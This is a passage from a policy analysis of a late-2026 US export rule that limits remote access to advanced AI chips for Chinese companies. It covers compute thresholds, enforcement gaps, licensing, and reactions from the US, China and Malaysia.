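Reaching the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP takes about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 300 B200s. That many B200s would fill a little over four racks of the kind that INF Tech's Indonesian provider bought. The table compares the threshold with the Diffusion Rule's exemption and with some clusters that Chinese companies have rented or planned to rent. The cluster figures are approximate because each Blackwell chip is counted as 2.5 H100s.

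| Limit or cluster | H100-equivalents | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 760 | 12 million | 1 |
| Diffusion Rule's yearly exemption for each recipient | 1,700 | 26.9 million | 2.2 |
| INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta | 5,760 | 91 million | 7.6 |
| All of Datasection's Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia | 37,500 | 593 million | 49 |
| Cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia | 90,000 | 1.4 billion | 118 |

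All the large rentals are far above the threshold. The threshold is also much stricter than the 10^26 operations that Heim and Egan proposed in 2023. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many operations.

Heim and Egan's limit applies to the operations in one training job, while the BIS limit applies to the capacity that a data center makes available. A customer with 760 H100s could perform about 2.4×10^24 operations in 90 days. That is enough to train a smaller model or adapt a large published one, but far too little to train a leading model from scratch.

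It is less clear how the rule treats several small customers. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering compute for "companies", while Wiley describes it as compute for "an entity". An operator with ten Chinese tenants using 100 H100s each would need a license if BIS adds their compute together, but not if it counts each tenant separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute across sites.

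### What the rule leaves out

The rule probably does not cover data centers inside the United States. It requires a license to export a chip or move or transfer it abroad, and Nvidia does none of these when it sells chips to Oracle for a site in Virginia. Wiley describes the rule as covering certain foreign data center activities and says it narrows but does not entirely reverse BIS's old position on cloud computing. ByteDance may therefore be able to keep renting in Northern Virginia, and other Chinese companies may consider the same route, as Tan expected.

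Small clusters are exempt, so an operator could keep several of them in data centers that don't work together. A large training run would be harder to hide this way, because the sites would need to be connected closely enough to share the work, and BIS would probably then count them as one.

The exception for recommender systems is a bigger problem for enforcement, because ByteDance could use the same chips to recommend videos or to train a language model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can usually distinguish training from other work, but companies train recommender systems too, so an inspector would need to tell one kind of training from another. This gives BIS a reason to want the detailed monitoring that Heim and Egan advised against, such as access to a customer's code. Without that monitoring, BIS would have to rely mostly on what ByteDance and its provider say.

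Nor does the rule control what happens to a finished model. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights.

### Whether monitored rentals can continue

The rule's stated purpose is to deny access. Its text says the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. BIS normally refuses to let Chinese companies ship the best chips to their own foreign sites.

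A license requirement still allows for approvals, and Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026) reports that BIS will review applications case by case. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, so this is weak evidence about American licensing policy. If the report is right, a Chinese company would have a better chance of renting chips in Malaysia than of owning them there, much as the "rent, not sell" proposal recommends.

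BIS could use such licenses to create the monitored access that the 2024 proposal failed to establish. It could approve a rental on condition that the operator names the final user, reports chip-hours every month and gives notice before a large training run. A license could also expire after a year, so that BIS could regularly tighten or loosen the terms without breaking a contract partway through.

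Some monitoring will increase even if BIS refuses every Chinese renter. License applications and monthly reports will give the US government a better record of who receives advanced chips in the five countries. The rule's ownership checks should expose more front companies, but they won't show how honest customers use the chips. The exemption for American companies may also shift business from operators like Indosat to operators like Oracle, which would subject more data centers to American legal demands for information.

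If BIS approves few licenses before the 90 days run out, the largest Chinese renters will have to leave or find operators willing to risk their own supply of chips. American agencies will then lose the providers' records of those renters and have little left to monitor.

Chinese renters would also have to accept the conditions. A company that needs chips for a commercial model might agree to report its chip-hours monthly, since good alternatives are scarce, but a company that works for the military probably would not. BIS would need enough staff to read and check the reports.

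The first decisions will come at a delicate time, because the 90-day window closes only weeks after the trade truce and China's suspension of some mineral controls expire. BIS may grant or refuse licenses based more on concerns about the supply of Chinese minerals and magnets than on any renter's conduct.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

The rule surprised people who follow export controls, partly because of who wrote it. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule came about a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid the Megaspeed scandal.

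The Treasury also runs the program that searches SWIFT messages and the office that enforces financial sanctions. Its role may mean that officials are starting to treat compute as they treat dollar clearing, but there is no direct evidence that they used the payment system as a model.

American companies and their lawyers have until January to comment. Morrison Foerster says that some of the changes were unexpected and will have "major implications" for many industries. It also objects that BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese renters are contestable. Operators have reason to worry about these claims because they signed the contracts for those projects under BIS's old position on cloud computing. A company that fears punishment for past rentals may be reluctant to tell BIS about them in a license application.

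China's commerce ministry said that the rule departed from the consensus reached by the two countries' leaders, according to Global Times. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual complaint about American laws that apply to business between other countries. It describes the rule fairly well, since a Singapore company may need a license to move chips to an Indonesian data center for a Chinese customer.

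### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's data centers have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with the rule while he sought clarification from Washington. He asked how the licenses would work and how the rule treated data center services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) carried a similar call for clearer guidance and support for companies.

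By December 1, Johari's main complaint was a lack of information. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they did not have proper records of who was buying the chips, and that Johari asked Washington for the importers' names. He told parliament the authorities needed customer records to prevent illegal re-exports to China, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

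This is a serious gap in a system that depends on local cooperation. Malaysia has the legal power to inspect a data center in Johor, but Nvidia and the US government may know more about which companies have chips there. Sharing the names would help both governments find missing chips. Malaysia would also get something in return for its cooperation, as European police forces did when the US Treasury shared leads from SWIFT.

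Malaysia accepts only part of the rule. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim agreed to it for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position is hard to reconcile with the rule, which requires a country license for all companies except American ones. Anwar also said Malaysia had to consider American companies' investments in its semiconductor industry, which gives him a strong reason not to push the dispute too far. On December 6 he called the matter "quite worrying" but under control, and two ministers were to assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

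### Why Congress might still act

The November rule does much of what supporters of the Remote Access Security Act wanted, but the bill would also cover the rental itself, so BIS could restrict a customer's use of chips that a data center already has. The bill could also give BIS authority over rentals inside the United States, because the export rules generally apply to goods located there. With that authority, BIS would have a clear legal basis for closing the Virginia route, or for making ByteDance's access there depend on regular reports.

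A law would also be harder to undo than a rule. BIS has just repealed a rule it published less than two years earlier, and a later administration could do the same to this one. A renter or a Malaysian lender deciding on a seven-year contract would probably take a statute more seriously. But the bill only authorizes controls, so BIS could still decide not to use them.

Other bills would support different parts of the policy. The Cloud Security Act would set up voluntary reporting, which would be much weaker than the compulsory reporting BIS proposed in 2024. The Chip Security Act and the STOP Shells Act deal with diverted chips and front companies. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
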